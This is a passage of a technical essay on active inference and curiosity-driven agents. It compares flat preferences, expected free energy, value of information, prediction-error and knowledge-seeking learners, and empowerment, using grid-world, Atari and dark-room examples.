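Preferences can also stop an agent from exploring while it still has a lot to learn. In one of the FrozenLake experiments, Sajid and colleagues penalised the hole but gave no reward for the Frisbee. The agent didn't know which of two squares had the hole, so it avoided both and wandered elsewhere until it ran out of its 15 moves. Visiting either square would have shown it where the hole was, but its dislike of the hole outweighed what it would have learned. It scored zero, as did the two reinforcement learning agents.

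With a reward for the Frisbee, the agent went to find it whether or not there was a penalty for the hole, and averaged over 99 points in about three moves. The penalty alone was enough to stop the agent from exploring, but adding the reward made it visit the same squares again.

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) examines how the form of an agent's preferences affects what it learns. The agent had to get from the top left corner of another 3×3 grid to the bottom right. It could see where it was but had to learn what its actions did. The study compared four kinds of preference, none of them flat. Some agents had a "hard" goal, with nearly all the probability on one square, and others had a "soft" goal, with the probability spread over several squares according to their distance from the target. Some agents also had an intermediate target for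 each step ("goal shaping").

Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes. Agents with hard goals and intermediate targets did best at the task, and all ten reached the corner every time from the eighth episode on. But they settled on one route and learned less about the effects of their actions. Agents without intermediate targets made more mistakes, though at least 60% of them reached the corner in most later episodes. They eventually discovered all six shortest routes. The researchers suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked one of the routes.

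The less the agent's preferences specified about how to reach its goal, the more it learned about the grid. An agent with flat preferences may well be the extreme case and learn the most. But it moves only in order to learn, so it has no reason to go anywhere once it expects to learn nothing, whereas an agent with a goal keeps moving for as long as it has the goal and may go on learning by accident.

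### Learning preferences from habit

So far the agents' preferences have been fixed, but an active inference agent can also learn its preferences, starting from flat ones. Sajid and colleagues had an agent on the frozen lake learn them by counting the outcomes it experienced. The more often it saw an outcome, the more it preferred that outcome. The agent kept a separate count for each time step, so it could learn to prefer ordinary ice for its first few moves and something else after that.

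At first the agent is equally likely to end up in the hole or at the Frisbee. Suppose it starts with a count of one each for positive, negative and neutral scores, and falls into the hole in its first episode. If that adds one to the negative count, its preference distribution becomes one half for the hole and one quarter for each of the other two outcomes. The agent now favours the hole over the Frisbee by 0.693 nats, so it is more likely to go back to the hole, and each return increases the count again. After five episodes in the hole, the agent favours it over the Frisbee by six to one, or 1.79 nats.

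Sajid and colleagues ran the simulation ten times for each of the two outcomes. Some agents came to seek the hole because they had fallen into it first, and others came to seek the Frisbee because they had reached it first. The agents differed only in what had happened to them. Sajid and colleagues imagine a hole-seeking agent observing its own behaviour and concluding that it enjoys spending time in holes.

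In another ten runs, the agent had to learn both its preferences and what the lake was like. At first every square was attractive because the agent knew so little about it. As it became more certain that it preferred the hole, it explored less, and after five episodes it went straight there. It stopped exploring because this preference outweighed whatever information was left, not because it had run out of things to learn.

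Sajid and colleagues don't regard the hole-seeking agent as a failure. They say that in active inference, an agent succeeds if it settles into a consistent way of behaving and maintains it, whatever the game's designer intended.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues took the idea further, with agents that used neural networks to learn a model of their surroundings. They first trained the model on data from random actions, then froze it and let the agent learn its preferences over 50 episodes. Some agents learned preferences between rewards, and others learned preferences between hidden states. All of them started from a uniform distribution. (As we saw earlier, a flat distribution over hidden states doesn't always leave information gain as the only thing that matters, so the two groups did not start out equally free of preferences.)

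On a lake that never changed, the agents with preferences between states soon kept to a small area. They saw the same things in every episode and became increasingly confident that they preferred them. When the map changed every 20 steps, they kept coming across new states, their preferences stayed uncertain, and they explored the most. When it changed after every step, they again stopped exploring. They learned to prefer two locations and went straight to one of them, whatever the map looked like. The authors compare this with the noisy television problem, in which a curious agent gets stuck watching random images because it can never predict them, whereas their agents learned to ignore the noise.

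The effect was weaker for agents that learned preferences between rewards. Most of the lake's tiles were neutral, so the agents saw neutral tiles most of the time and tended to prefer them. There were also too few kinds of reward for very different preferences to develop.

In a three-dimensional room with grey walls and a floor of red and green tiles, the agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls. If an agent started an episode next to a wall, it stayed there. This is another form of the dark room problem. An agent that starts with no preferences and explores its surroundings can end up staring at a blank wall, because the wall is what it has seen most often.

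The paper points out that a designer who gives up the reward signal also loses the only clear way to tell the agent what to do. It advises against using the method where someone needs to control the agent's behaviour, as in a self-driving car.

### The diner who likes spaghetti

Junker and colleagues object that this isn't how anyone learns what they like. They imagine an agent staying in an Italian village with only one restaurant. It can't read the menu and doesn't know what it wants, so it orders a different dish every night until it has tried them all. Then it orders at random and keeps a tally. By chance it has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it begins to favour spaghetti, which increases spaghetti's lead. Eventually it concludes that it likes spaghetti and eats only spaghetti from then on.

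The story leaves out whether the spaghetti tastes good. Real diners can tell from a single bite whether they like a dish, however often they have eaten it. They can also get tired of a dish they have every night. Some preferences, such as an aversion to pain, don't have to be learned. An agent that learns only from how often it encounters things can't make these distinctions, and if it meets obstacles more often than its goal, it will learn to seek obstacles.

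Junker and colleagues also make the more theoretical objection that a Humean agent needs to be able to want one thing and expect another. They give the example of an agent that prefers seeing red but finds that everything around it is blue. It learns to expect blue and goes on preferring red. If it learned its preferences in the same way as its beliefs, it would come to prefer blue as well. They conclude that if preferences follow the same rule as beliefs, the defender of active inference will find it hard to explain how the two can differ, and if preferences follow a different rule, the agent has something very like desires.

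I think the first half of this is slightly too strong.

The hole-seeking agent still knows which square has the Frisbee. Its beliefs about what it would find in each place on the lake are distinct from its preferences, which follow what it has experienced, even if the agent updates both by counting. But it can't prefer anything other than what it expects to experience. The diner has the same limitation. It may know exactly what the kitchen would bring if it ordered the fish, but it both likes and expects spaghetti.

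The two papers by Sajid and her co-authors came out before the objection, but they support a partial reply. Sajid and her co-authors accept that learned preferences may be odd or even harmful, and they mention kleptomania as a human example of a preference at odds with a person's goals. They also report that agents keep exploring if they gradually lose their counts, which might explain how a diner could tire of spaghetti and start trying other dishes again. But forgetting doesn't explain how the diner could dislike a dish at the first bite. That would require a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones regardless of how often they occur, which an agent that starts with flat preferences and learns only by counting doesn't have.

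## How other agents behave when every outcome is worth the same

The standard theory of rational choice assigns no separate value to information. An agent that follows it chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Such an agent looks at the ball in the dark room only if looking helps it reach an outcome with higher utility, which is impossible when all outcomes have the same utility.

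### What information is worth to a utility maximiser

Decision theorists measure how useful an observation is by its value of information. This is the expected utility of choosing after the observation, minus the expected utility of choosing without it. Suppose the agent in the dark room has to guess the ball's colour, and wins 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it guesses blindly, it expects to win 0.5. If it first switches on the dim lamp, which shows the true colour 90% of the time, and guesses the colour it sees, it expects to win 0.9. The lamp's value of information is therefore 0.4.

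In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that the value of free information is never negative. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof, which rests on one inequality. Let U(a, s) be the utility of act a in state s, and let

f(a, o) = Σ P(s) P(o | s) U(a, s), summed over the states s

This is how much act a contributes to expected utility in the cases where the agent observes o. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each observation, so its expected utility is the sum, over all o, of the largest value of f. An agent that doesn't look has to pick a single act for all the observations. The first agent can't do worse, because it could ignore what it saw and choose as the second one does. In the guessing game, f is 0.45 if the guess matches the colour on show and 0.05 if it doesn't, so looking gives 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, compared with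 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 for not looking.

Now suppose every outcome has the same utility, c. Then f(a, o) is c times the probability of o for every act a. The total is c with or without looking, so the value of the information is exactly zero, regardless of how reliable the lamp is or how unsure the agent was.

Information can also be worthless to an agent that cares about outcomes. Suppose the agent wins 10 for correctly guessing red but only 1 for correctly guessing blue. If it doesn't look at the lamp, it should guess red, with expected winnings of 5. If it looks and the lamp shows blue, the ball still has a 0.1 probability of being red, so the expected winnings are 1.0 for guessing red and 0.9 for guessing blue. It should guess red whatever the lamp shows, so looking doesn't increase its expected winnings, although the information gain is 0.368 nats, as before.

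Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked in 1957 why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell finds earlier answers in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson's 1931 paper on repeated bets, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book. All of them justify gathering evidence by what the agent can do with it.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the theorem assumes the observation doesn't disturb what the agent cares about. In his counterexample, taken from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello lights a match to make sure it is dry. The theorem also assumes the agent is certain that it will update its beliefs properly and then choose the best act. It fails in evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act partly by what the act is a sign of. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it doesn't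 extend to agents with imprecise beliefs either, under the existing theories of how such agents should choose.

None of these exceptions makes a difference to an agent with constant utility. Its expected utility is c even if the match is spent, even if it updates its beliefs badly, and under every probability in an imprecise set, so information can neither help nor harm it.

So the agent is indifferent between looking and not looking, which is different from preferring the dark. A tie-breaking rule might make it switch on the lamp every time. If it uses the softmax rule, it will choose the lamp half the time at any precision, whereas the active inference agent with flat preferences chose it more often than that. A small charge for electricity would also separate the two. It would keep the utility maximiser in the dark, while the active inference agent would tend to pay as long as the charge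 mattered less to it than the information. (Strictly, an agent that minds the charge no longer values all outcomes equally.)

### Why information gain is not the value of information

Active inference researchers have sometimes called the information-gain term the "value of information". Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, distinguishes information gain from the value of information and asks how closely one approximates the other. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe the state directly.) The value of information is a difference in expected reward, so it depends on the decisions the agent has to make, whereas information gain depends only on the agent's beliefs and how outcomes relate to states.

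Uncertainty also affects the two quantities differently. In the guessing game, a utility maximiser that can't look again does better the more it knows: it expects to win 0.5 with an even split, 0.9 when it is 90% sure and 0.99 when it is 99% sure. An agent that seeks information gain can gain the most when it knows least, as the shrinking gains from repeated looks at the lamp showed. Wei proves this in general and warns that such an agent may be "distracted" from its task by the chance to learn more.

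According to Wei, a designer who cares about reward might add information gain to help make up for a limitation in how the agent plans. Ordinary active inference agents compare fixed sequences of moves, as the utility-maximising mouse did in the T-shaped maze. This method, which Wei calls open-loop planning, leaves out the benefit of being able to react to future observations. The information-gain term adds back something that often goes with that benefit. Wei proves an upper limit on how much reward an active inference agent can lose compared with an ideal planner, and this limit is lower than the one for an open-loop planner without the term.

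A lower limit on the possible loss doesn't guarantee a lower loss, and the theorem needs strong assumptions. One is that every action the agents take yields at least 2 nats of information. Learning whether a ball is red or blue yields at most 0.693 nats, and even a perfect observation must distinguish at least eight equally likely states to yield 2. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and says that in many practical problems the value of information soon falls to zero.

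This defence of information gain no longer applies when preferences are flat, because all policies earn the same reward and there is no loss for the extra term to reduce. Wei also shows that the advantage of planning for the next observation is at most proportional to the size of the largest reward times the square root of twice the information gain. If all rewards are zero, this advantage is zero however much the agent would learn. The dim lamp's information gain of 0.368 nats therefore overestimates the value of its information, which is zero.

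Designers usually limit an agent's curiosity by giving its preferences more weight. In Wei's version, the agent maximises the sum of reward and 1/λ times information gain, so a large λ makes it concentrate on reward. Raising λ has no such effect when every outcome has the same reward. Information gain still decides the ranking of policies at any finite λ, because dividing it by λ doesn't change their order.

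Wei describes a similar design called active sensing, which rewards the agent for having a low-entropy belief rather than for lowering the entropy. Every coin toss gives the agent new information, but active sensing gives it no reason to toss a coin it has already seen, because it ends up equally certain whether it leaves the coin alone or tosses it and looks again.

### Learners without a task reward

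A reinforcement learner that gets no reward is in much the same position as the utility maximiser, as the Q-learning agent showed when it circled the frozen lake. But a constant reward can make some outcomes worth more than others if the game can end. With a reward of 1 on every step, the agent collects more by staying alive. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that this alone is enough for a high score in some Atari games, such as Breakout. A constant negative reward makes the agent try to end the game as soon as it can. For every outcome to be worth the same, the total reward must be equal over each possible future, so Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that tells the agent a game has ended.

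To make such a learner explore, designers give it an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself. In the study by Burda and colleagues, one neural network turned each screen into a short list of numbers, or features. A second network predicted the next features from the current screen and the agent's action. The reward was the prediction error. As the second network improved, familiar parts of the game became predictable and gave less reward, which drove the agent towards parts it had seldom seen.

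In theory, the reward these agents maximise is the surprise of the next observation, which an agent in the dark room problem is supposed to minimise.

The researchers tried the method in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the games' scores only to evaluate the agents. They compared several ways of computing features. Predicting raw pixels worked badly. Features from a network with fixed random weights worked surprisingly well, and agents that used them outscored a randomly acting agent in 70% of the Atari games. Agents that used features from a network trained to infer which action had led from one screen to the next did so in 75%.

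In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated robot with jointed legs developed something like a walk. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the program running the game.

Burda and colleagues attribute the Breakout result to what the agent finds hard to predict. The more bricks it knocks out, the more complicated the remaining pattern becomes, and it scores points as a by-product. Losing its last life returns it to the full wall, which it has seen many times, so it avoids losing. A spectator would probably say it wanted to win, or at least to survive.

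These scores, like those on the frozen lake, should be read with caution because they measure exploration only where exploring earns points. Game designers tend to arrange their games that way, but in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent did worse than random play. Still, the comparison with a random agent is better evidence here than on the lake, because the curious agents beat it in most of the games and developed skills that random movement would be very unlikely to produce.

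### The noisy television

A reward for prediction error exposes an agent to the noisy television problem, because the reward for watching something random never runs out.

In the dark room, for example, the dim lamp and the lamp that glows at random both start with an expected surprise of 0.693 nats, because each is equally likely to show red or blue. A prediction-error learner is indifferent between them, even though only the dim lamp gives information about the ball. Suppose the ball is red and the learner has found out that the dim lamp usually shows red. The dim lamp's expected surprise drops to 0.325 nats while the random lamp's stays at 0.693, so the learner now prefers the random lamp, from which it can learn nothing.

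Burda and colleagues tested the idea by putting a television in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from a goal that paid a reward of 1. It never found the goal without curiosity, but with curiosity it usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added the television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Because the agents also had a task reward, we can't tell from the experiment how long an agent with only curiosity would have watched the television.

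The channel button mattered because it let the agent cause the changes itself. Features trained to identify the agent's actions should filter out changes the agent doesn't cause, such as leaves moving in the wind, but they were unlikely to filter out the channel changes. Burda and colleagues add that the problem can occur even if the world isn't truly random, because an agent may also fail to predict something when its model is too simple or when it can't see enough.

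Rewarding an agent for information gain about how the world works does not keep it watching a television it knows to be random, because all its uncertainty about the television is ambiguity, which this reward leaves out. Intrinsic rewards for improving the agent's predictions should also stop, because watching the television never makes the next picture easier to predict.

However, information about how the world works is different from information about its hidden states. If the agent's model treats each picture as a new hidden state, every picture brings information gain, just as every toss of the coin did. The 2026 paper *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* avoids this by keeping information about parameters and dropping information about states. The noisy television problem has influenced the design of curious agents since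 2018, and it also constrains active inference agents.

### Agents whose utility is information

Another way to build a curious agent is to have it maximise expected utility, with utility defined as knowledge. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes this as a model of an intelligence that needs no teacher. Orseau places the agent halfway between two idealised systems, Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction predicts observations by weighing all computable hypotheses, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI uses such predictions to choose the actions that will bring the most reward. Orseau's agent aims to explore its world completely instead of pursuing reward.

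*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes two versions of the knowledge-seeking agent. The entropy-seeking agent favours observations to which its mixture of hypotheses assigns low probability. The information-seeking agent maximises the expected change in the weights it gives its hypotheses. Both add up their expected gains over a fixed lifetime, so they may accept uninformative observations now to reach informative ones later.

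*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that the two versions have the same aim in a world without randomness. Information gain is the agent's uncertainty about its next observation, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew which hypothesis was true. If each hypothesis predicts exactly what will happen, nothing is subtracted, so all of the agent's uncertainty about its next observation comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true. In a noisy world, the entropy-seeking agent gets stuck watching noise. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could call this self-delusion.

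To fix this, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter developed the information-seeking version in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (2013). They prove that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents on small grids, put them next to a square that gave off random signals, drawn from so many possibilities that each was less probable than anything the agents expected to see by exploring. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the square. The information-seeking agent ignored it. With 1,000 equally likely signals, for example, each would carry 6.9 nats of surprise but no information about the rest of the grid.

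Orseau and colleagues also report that their agent avoids traps it can't get out of. It probably does so because a trapped agent has little left to learn. The agent on the frozen lake readily fell into the hole, but reaching the Frisbee would also have ended the episode, so it lost no further opportunities by falling in. Like the Breakout player, a knowledge-seeking agent may protect itself without valuing its survival.

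A knowledge-seeking agent is indifferent between red and blue as such, but it assigns more utility to a future in which it learns more, so its utility function isn't flat. If the designer made that utility constant too, the theorem would apply and the agent would have no reason to look. Active inference keeps information gain outside the preference distribution, so a designer can flatten the preferences without removing the agent's drive to seek information.

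### Keeping options open

Some agents without a task reward seek control instead of knowledge. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) defines empowerment as how much an agent's actions could influence what it later observes. It is the maximum mutual information between actions and later observations over all possible distributions of actions. An agent has high empowerment if it can bring about many different results and reliably choose between them.

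Suppose an agent on an empty 3×3 grid always sees where it is and can either stay put or move to a neighbouring square. In a corner it has three possible results, so its empowerment one step ahead is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. In the centre it has five, or 1.61 nats. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore walk to the centre and stay there. If it falls into a hole it can't leave, its empowerment is zero.

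An agent that seeks empowerment is attracted to the centre of the grid even when it already knows everything about the grid, because its options don't run out as it learns. An information seeker with the same knowledge would be indifferent between the squares.

A television that shows random pictures adds nothing to an agent's empowerment, because the agent can't control what appears. But if the agent has a remote control for 100 channels, each with a different fixed picture, the buttons alone give it 4.6 nats of empowerment. The agent may stay beside the remote long after it has seen every channel, and it doesn't need to press anything.

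The dark room shows the same difference. An agent that can turn the lamp on or off has one bit (0.693 nats) of empowerment, because it can choose between darkness and a coloured glow. The random lamp gives it as much empowerment as the dim one. Empowerment makes the switch worth having, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to find out the colour of the ball.

Kiefer sees a closer relation between active inference and empowerment than this example suggests. He argues that when an active inference agent chooses states that make its observations informative, it in effect also strengthens the link between its actions and observations. He quotes an earlier claim that empowerment is a special case of active inference in which all policies are equally risky. With flat preferences, though, policies can still differ in risk. In the dark room, staying in the dark had a higher risk than switching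 on either lamp.

Kiefer compares both theories with the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to pass through as many different actions and states as it can over its lifetime. Its proponents reverse the usual explanation of curiosity, arguing that food and safety are valuable because they let the agent keep exploring, and that death is bad because it leaves the agent with nothing to vary. The objective is a weighted sum of the unpredictability of the agent's actions and that of the states that follow. If the weight on states is positive, a source of random states rewards the agent directly, so a noisy television should attract it.

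### The designs side by side

The table shows what each design does when every external outcome is worth the same. For the reinforcement learners, "flat" means that the total task reward is the same in every possible future.

| Design | What is flat | What remains | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximiser | Utility of all outcomes | Nothing | Is indifferent between looking and not looking |
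| Reinforcement learner without intrinsic reward | Task reward | Nothing | Has no reason to explore |
| Learner rewarded for prediction error | Task reward | Surprise at the next observation | Explores, but noise can trap it |
| Entropy-seeking agent | Value of outcomes apart from their surprise | Surprise over its lifetime | Explores a world without randomness, but noise can trap it |
| Information-seeking agent | Value of outcomes apart from what they teach | Information about how the world works | Explores and ignores noise |
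| Empowerment maximiser | Value of particular outcomes | Number of results it can reliably choose between | Goes where it has most control, even with nothing left to learn |
| Active inference agent | Preferences over outcomes | Information about hidden states and parameters | Explores until it expects to learn nothing more |

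## Does the drive follow from belief updating or from the chosen objective?

Reinforcement learners become curious because their designers add a reward for prediction error or something like it. Some active inference theorists claim that their agents need no such addition. On the strongest version of this claim, any agent that minimises free energy has to seek information, so curiosity follows from inference alone. The agent in the dark room would then switch on the lamp for the same reason it updates its belief after seeing the ball.

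### The argument from free energy

The claim starts from the free energy principle, Friston's proposal that living things and other self-organising systems act so as to keep their surprise low. Surprise is often too hard to calculate, but variational free energy is never lower than surprise, so an agent can minimise that instead. The rest of the argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*:

1. An active inference agent minimises free energy through its actions as well as its beliefs.
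2. It chooses a policy by inferring which policy it is going to follow, so it needs a prior belief about its own choices.
3. Suppose this prior belief did not favour policies that minimise free energy in the future. The agent would then infer, and carry out, policies that fail to minimise it.
4. It would not be a free-energy-minimising agent after all, which contradicts the first step.
5. The agent must therefore expect itself to choose policies that minimise free energy. For outcomes it has yet to observe, that means expected free energy.
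6. Expected free energy includes information gain, so the agent seeks information.

The weak point is the fifth step. Steps one to four show at most that the agent must minimise some free energy of future outcomes, which can be defined in more than one way. Sajid and colleagues, who defend active inference, concede that the reductio is heuristic and does not tell us how to construct expected free energy. They choose the usual formula because it produces both exploration and the pursuit of preferred outcomes.

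Picking the formula partly because it makes agents curious is a sensible way to model curious animals, but theorists can't then cite the formula to show that agents had to be curious.

### A cost that turns into a gain

Variational free energy is the sum of two terms, inaccuracy and complexity. Inaccuracy is high if the agent's belief makes the outcome it has just seen improbable. Complexity is the distance between the agent's new belief and its old one.

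Suppose the agent has switched on the dim lamp and seen red. If it keeps its even split between red and blue, its complexity is zero but its inaccuracy is 1.204 nats, because it still gives blue a 50% probability and a blue ball would look red only one time in ten. If it becomes 90% sure of red, the inaccuracy falls to 0.325 and the complexity rises to 0.368. Their sum, 0.693, is the lowest total the agent can reach.

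Minimising variational free energy therefore determines what the agent believes after it looks, but gives it no reason to look. Changing its beliefs adds a penalty of 0.368 nats, but the improvement in accuracy is larger. In the expected free energy of the lamp, the same 0.368 nats count as information gain, so the agent's score improves the more it expects to change its beliefs.

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley ask where this change of sign comes from. They keep variational free energy as it is, apart from making it depend on a policy and averaging over predicted outcomes. They call the result the free energy of the future, or FEF. Next to expected free energy, G, it looks like this:

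FEF(π) = E[ ln Q(s | o, π) − ln C(o, s) ]

G(π) = E[ ln Q(s | π) − ln C(o, s) ]

C(o, s) is the agent's model of outcomes and states together, biased towards the outcomes it prefers. The formulas differ only in their first term. FEF uses the belief the agent will hold after the outcome, as variational free energy does, whereas G uses the belief it holds beforehand. Splitting each formula in two shows what this does:

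FEF(π) = − E[ ln C(o | s) ] + information gain

G(π) = − E[ ln C(o) ] − information gain

The agent chooses the policy with the lowest score. Information gain raises a policy's score under FEF but lowers it under G, and subtracting the information gain from FEF gives exactly G. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information-seeking term is in G "by construction" and does not come from variational inference.

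They also say that an agent using FEF would pursue reward while exploring as little as possible. I think this goes too far when preferences are flat. G is then ln n minus the information gain, and FEF adds the information gain back, so it equals ln n for every policy. The dim lamp adds 0.368 nats to the complexity term but improves the accuracy term by the same amount. Like the utility maximiser with constant utility, the agent has no reason to switch the lamp on or to avoid it.

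It is also what we should expect if the aim is to reduce surprise. Relative to flat preferences, every outcome is equally surprising, so switching on the dim lamp lowers the agent's expected free energy but not its surprise. Millidge and colleagues make the point in general terms. FEF is never below the expected surprise, so an agent that pushes FEF down limits its surprise too. Expected free energy is normally below the expected surprise, and the agent can lower it just by learning more. (The exception is an agent whose errors of inference outweigh its information gain.)

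### Four objectives in one dark room

Millidge and colleagues wanted to keep curiosity, so they proposed another objective, the free energy of the expected future (FEEF). It measures the distance between the agent's joint prediction of outcomes and states and what the agent desires. FEEF contains the same information-gain term as G. It also reduces to variational free energy once the agent has the observation, so the agent can use one formula for both inference and planning. Millidge and colleagues suggest one could argue that the free energy principle requires FEEF, but they leave open which objective it requires, if any.

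They expect that FEEF can replace G in many agents. But FEEF also rewards unpredictable outcomes. When we add up its terms, ambiguity cancels and only risk remains, so an agent with flat preferences finds the random lamp as attractive as the dim one. Sajid and colleagues reject an alternative of this kind in a footnote, because its agents are less averse to ambiguity and don't seek information. They say they keep ambiguity in the formula because "active inference deals with curious agents".

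The table gives each objective's score in nats, calculated from the definitions, for the three policies in the dark room. The objective in the last row measures surprise against the agent's own predictions instead of a preference distribution.

| Objective | Stay in the dark | Dim lamp | Random lamp | What the agent favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy (G) | 1.099 | 0.731 | 1.099 | The dim lamp |
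| Free energy of the future (FEF) | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 | Nothing |
| Free energy of the expected future (FEEF) | 1.099 | 0.405 | 0.405 | Either lamp |
| Expected surprise by its own predictions | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | The dark |

All four agents would draw the same conclusion from a glimpse of red, because they all update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They differ only in how they choose what to do, so belief updating can't explain why the agent goes to the lamp.

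### A cue the agent cannot use

*Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations that show the same dependence on the objective. The agent was in a T-shaped maze like the mouse's, with a reward in the left or right arm and a cue in the lower arm showing which. It planned two moves ahead, so it had 16 policies to compare.

The cue was always correct, but the researchers varied how reliably the reward appeared in its assigned arm. In one condition the reward appeared there 90% of the time, so the cue was useful. In another it appeared there 50% of the time, so each arm gave a reward half the time, whichever arm was assigned. The agent could still learn the assigned arm from the cue, but the assignment no longer affected anything else it might see or get.

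The agent that minimised expected free energy went to the cue even when it was useless, because the cue still reduced its uncertainty about a hidden state. A second agent was indifferent to the useless cue, but when the cue was useful, it planned to visit the cue and then an arm.

The second agent used a constrained Bethe free energy. Bethe free energy is a form of variational free energy that splits into local pieces, so software can minimise it automatically. The constraint makes the agent commit to one definite outcome for each future step, because it will observe something even though it doesn't yet know what. Van de Laar and colleagues show that this makes the agent favour policies whose outcomes it can predict precisely.

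Their formula shows why the agent valued one cue and not the other. If the cue is useful, visiting it and then the indicated arm gives the most likely pair of outcomes a probability of 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. If the agent instead waits at the start, where it sees a random signal, and then picks an arm, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. With the useless cue, both plans give 0.25. The agent therefore values a cue only if it makes later outcomes easier to predict.

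Van de Laar and colleagues describe this as an epistemic drive, and it still distinguished between policies when they set the value of the reward to zero. But it differs from the drive in expected free energy. In another of their examples, an agent without preferences chooses between a lever that produces either of two outcomes at random and a lever that always produces the same one. It favours the second lever, from which it has nothing to learn. By the same formula, an agent with flat preferences would stay in the dark room, where it knows exactly what it will see.

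They also tested the Bethe free energy without the constraint. When the reward had no value, this agent had no preference among the 16 policies. Its objective is also called predicted free energy, which Millidge and colleagues regard as equivalent to FEF, so the simulation agrees with the calculation for the dark room.

### When the information term does not produce exploration

An objective may include a term labelled "epistemic value" and still fail to make an agent explore. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) trained neural-network agents to drag a shape across an image into the correct corner. An agent that maximised reward alone learned the task. An agent whose objective also included the epistemic value term chose "down" almost every time and failed. Adding even 1% of the term after 200,000 rounds of training sharply reduced the agent's reward.

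The cause was the form of the information term. One network predicted the next hidden state, and another inferred that state from the next image. The term was the divergence between their outputs. The agent minimised it, so it did best when the image left its prediction unchanged. By always choosing "down", it became very good at predicting what "down" would do. An agent that uses the standard formula instead maximises the divergence between its earlier and later beliefs.

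Champion and colleagues derived this term by approximating a published definition of expected free energy. In that definition, the belief after the observation depends on which outcome the agent imagines, and the average has a negative sign. Their approximation removed that dependence, and the term became positive. They also tried three variations, and none of those agents solved the task either. The experiment is therefore evidence only about these versions of the term, and an agent that calculated information gain correctly might have explored.

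They also ran a smaller experiment using exact probabilities in tables, with no neural networks. The information term fell when they made the outcomes less informative, as it should. But it also fell when they shifted the model's prior belief about hidden states away from the state the policy was expected to produce, even though this increased the difference between the beliefs before and after the observation. The formula calculates these two beliefs from different starting points, so its result equals the true information gain minus a penalty for the mismatch. This penalty can steer an agent towards states that its prior already made likely.

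Information gain can fail to guide an agent even when the calculation is correct. Consider an agent that moves along a line and senses its position with some error. Each move shifts it by a known distance, and all the errors follow normal distributions, which makes this a simple linear Gaussian model. If the agent's uncertainty about its next position has a variance of 4 and the sensor's error has a variance of 1, the information gain is

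½ ln(1 + 4/1) = 0.805 nats

The length of the move doesn't appear in the formula, because moving a bell curve along a line doesn't change its width. The agent will learn 0.805 nats wherever it goes. If its preferences are flat, it has no reason to choose one move over another, however uncertain it is. It would have a reason to explore if the sensor worked better in some places than in others, because the information gain would then depend on where it went.

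### How defenders derive the objective

One reply to Millidge and colleagues is that nobody needs to derive expected free energy from variational free energy. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) presents planning as the result of giving an agent the prior belief that it is more likely to follow paths with low expected free energy. It justifies the formula by its two parts, which statisticians already consider worth having: information gain, as in the theory of optimal experiments, and costs, as in decision theory.

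This is a good reason to use the formula, but it implies that the drive does not follow from belief updating alone. The prior belief that the agent will take informative paths is an extra assumption. Bayes' rule specifies how to revise prior beliefs, and it would work equally well if the agent expected to take uninformative paths.

A more ambitious reply comes from physics. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) treats expected free energy as a way to specify the most likely path of an autonomous system, by analogy with the path of least action in mechanics. If so, the formula describes how certain systems behave, and no one has to choose it. Millidge and colleagues consider a related derivation from statistical physics and answer that one must still justify the more general free energy from which it starts. Their analysis covers only discrete time steps, so they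 allow that there may be a deeper connection in continuous time, where the theory began.

Even if the physical argument succeeds for living things, it doesn't apply to every agent that updates its beliefs by minimising free energy. A programmer can give a simulated agent any objective in the dark-room table, and the agent will run.

Recent work has tried to make planning once more a case of minimising variational free energy, by changing the agent's model. The theorem in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) adds a preference prior and several "epistemic priors" to the model. Minimising the variational free energy of this enlarged model then means minimising the average expected free energy of the agent's policies, plus a penalty for departing from the agent's original beliefs. According to the paper's 2026 version, this requires no special cost function for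 planning.

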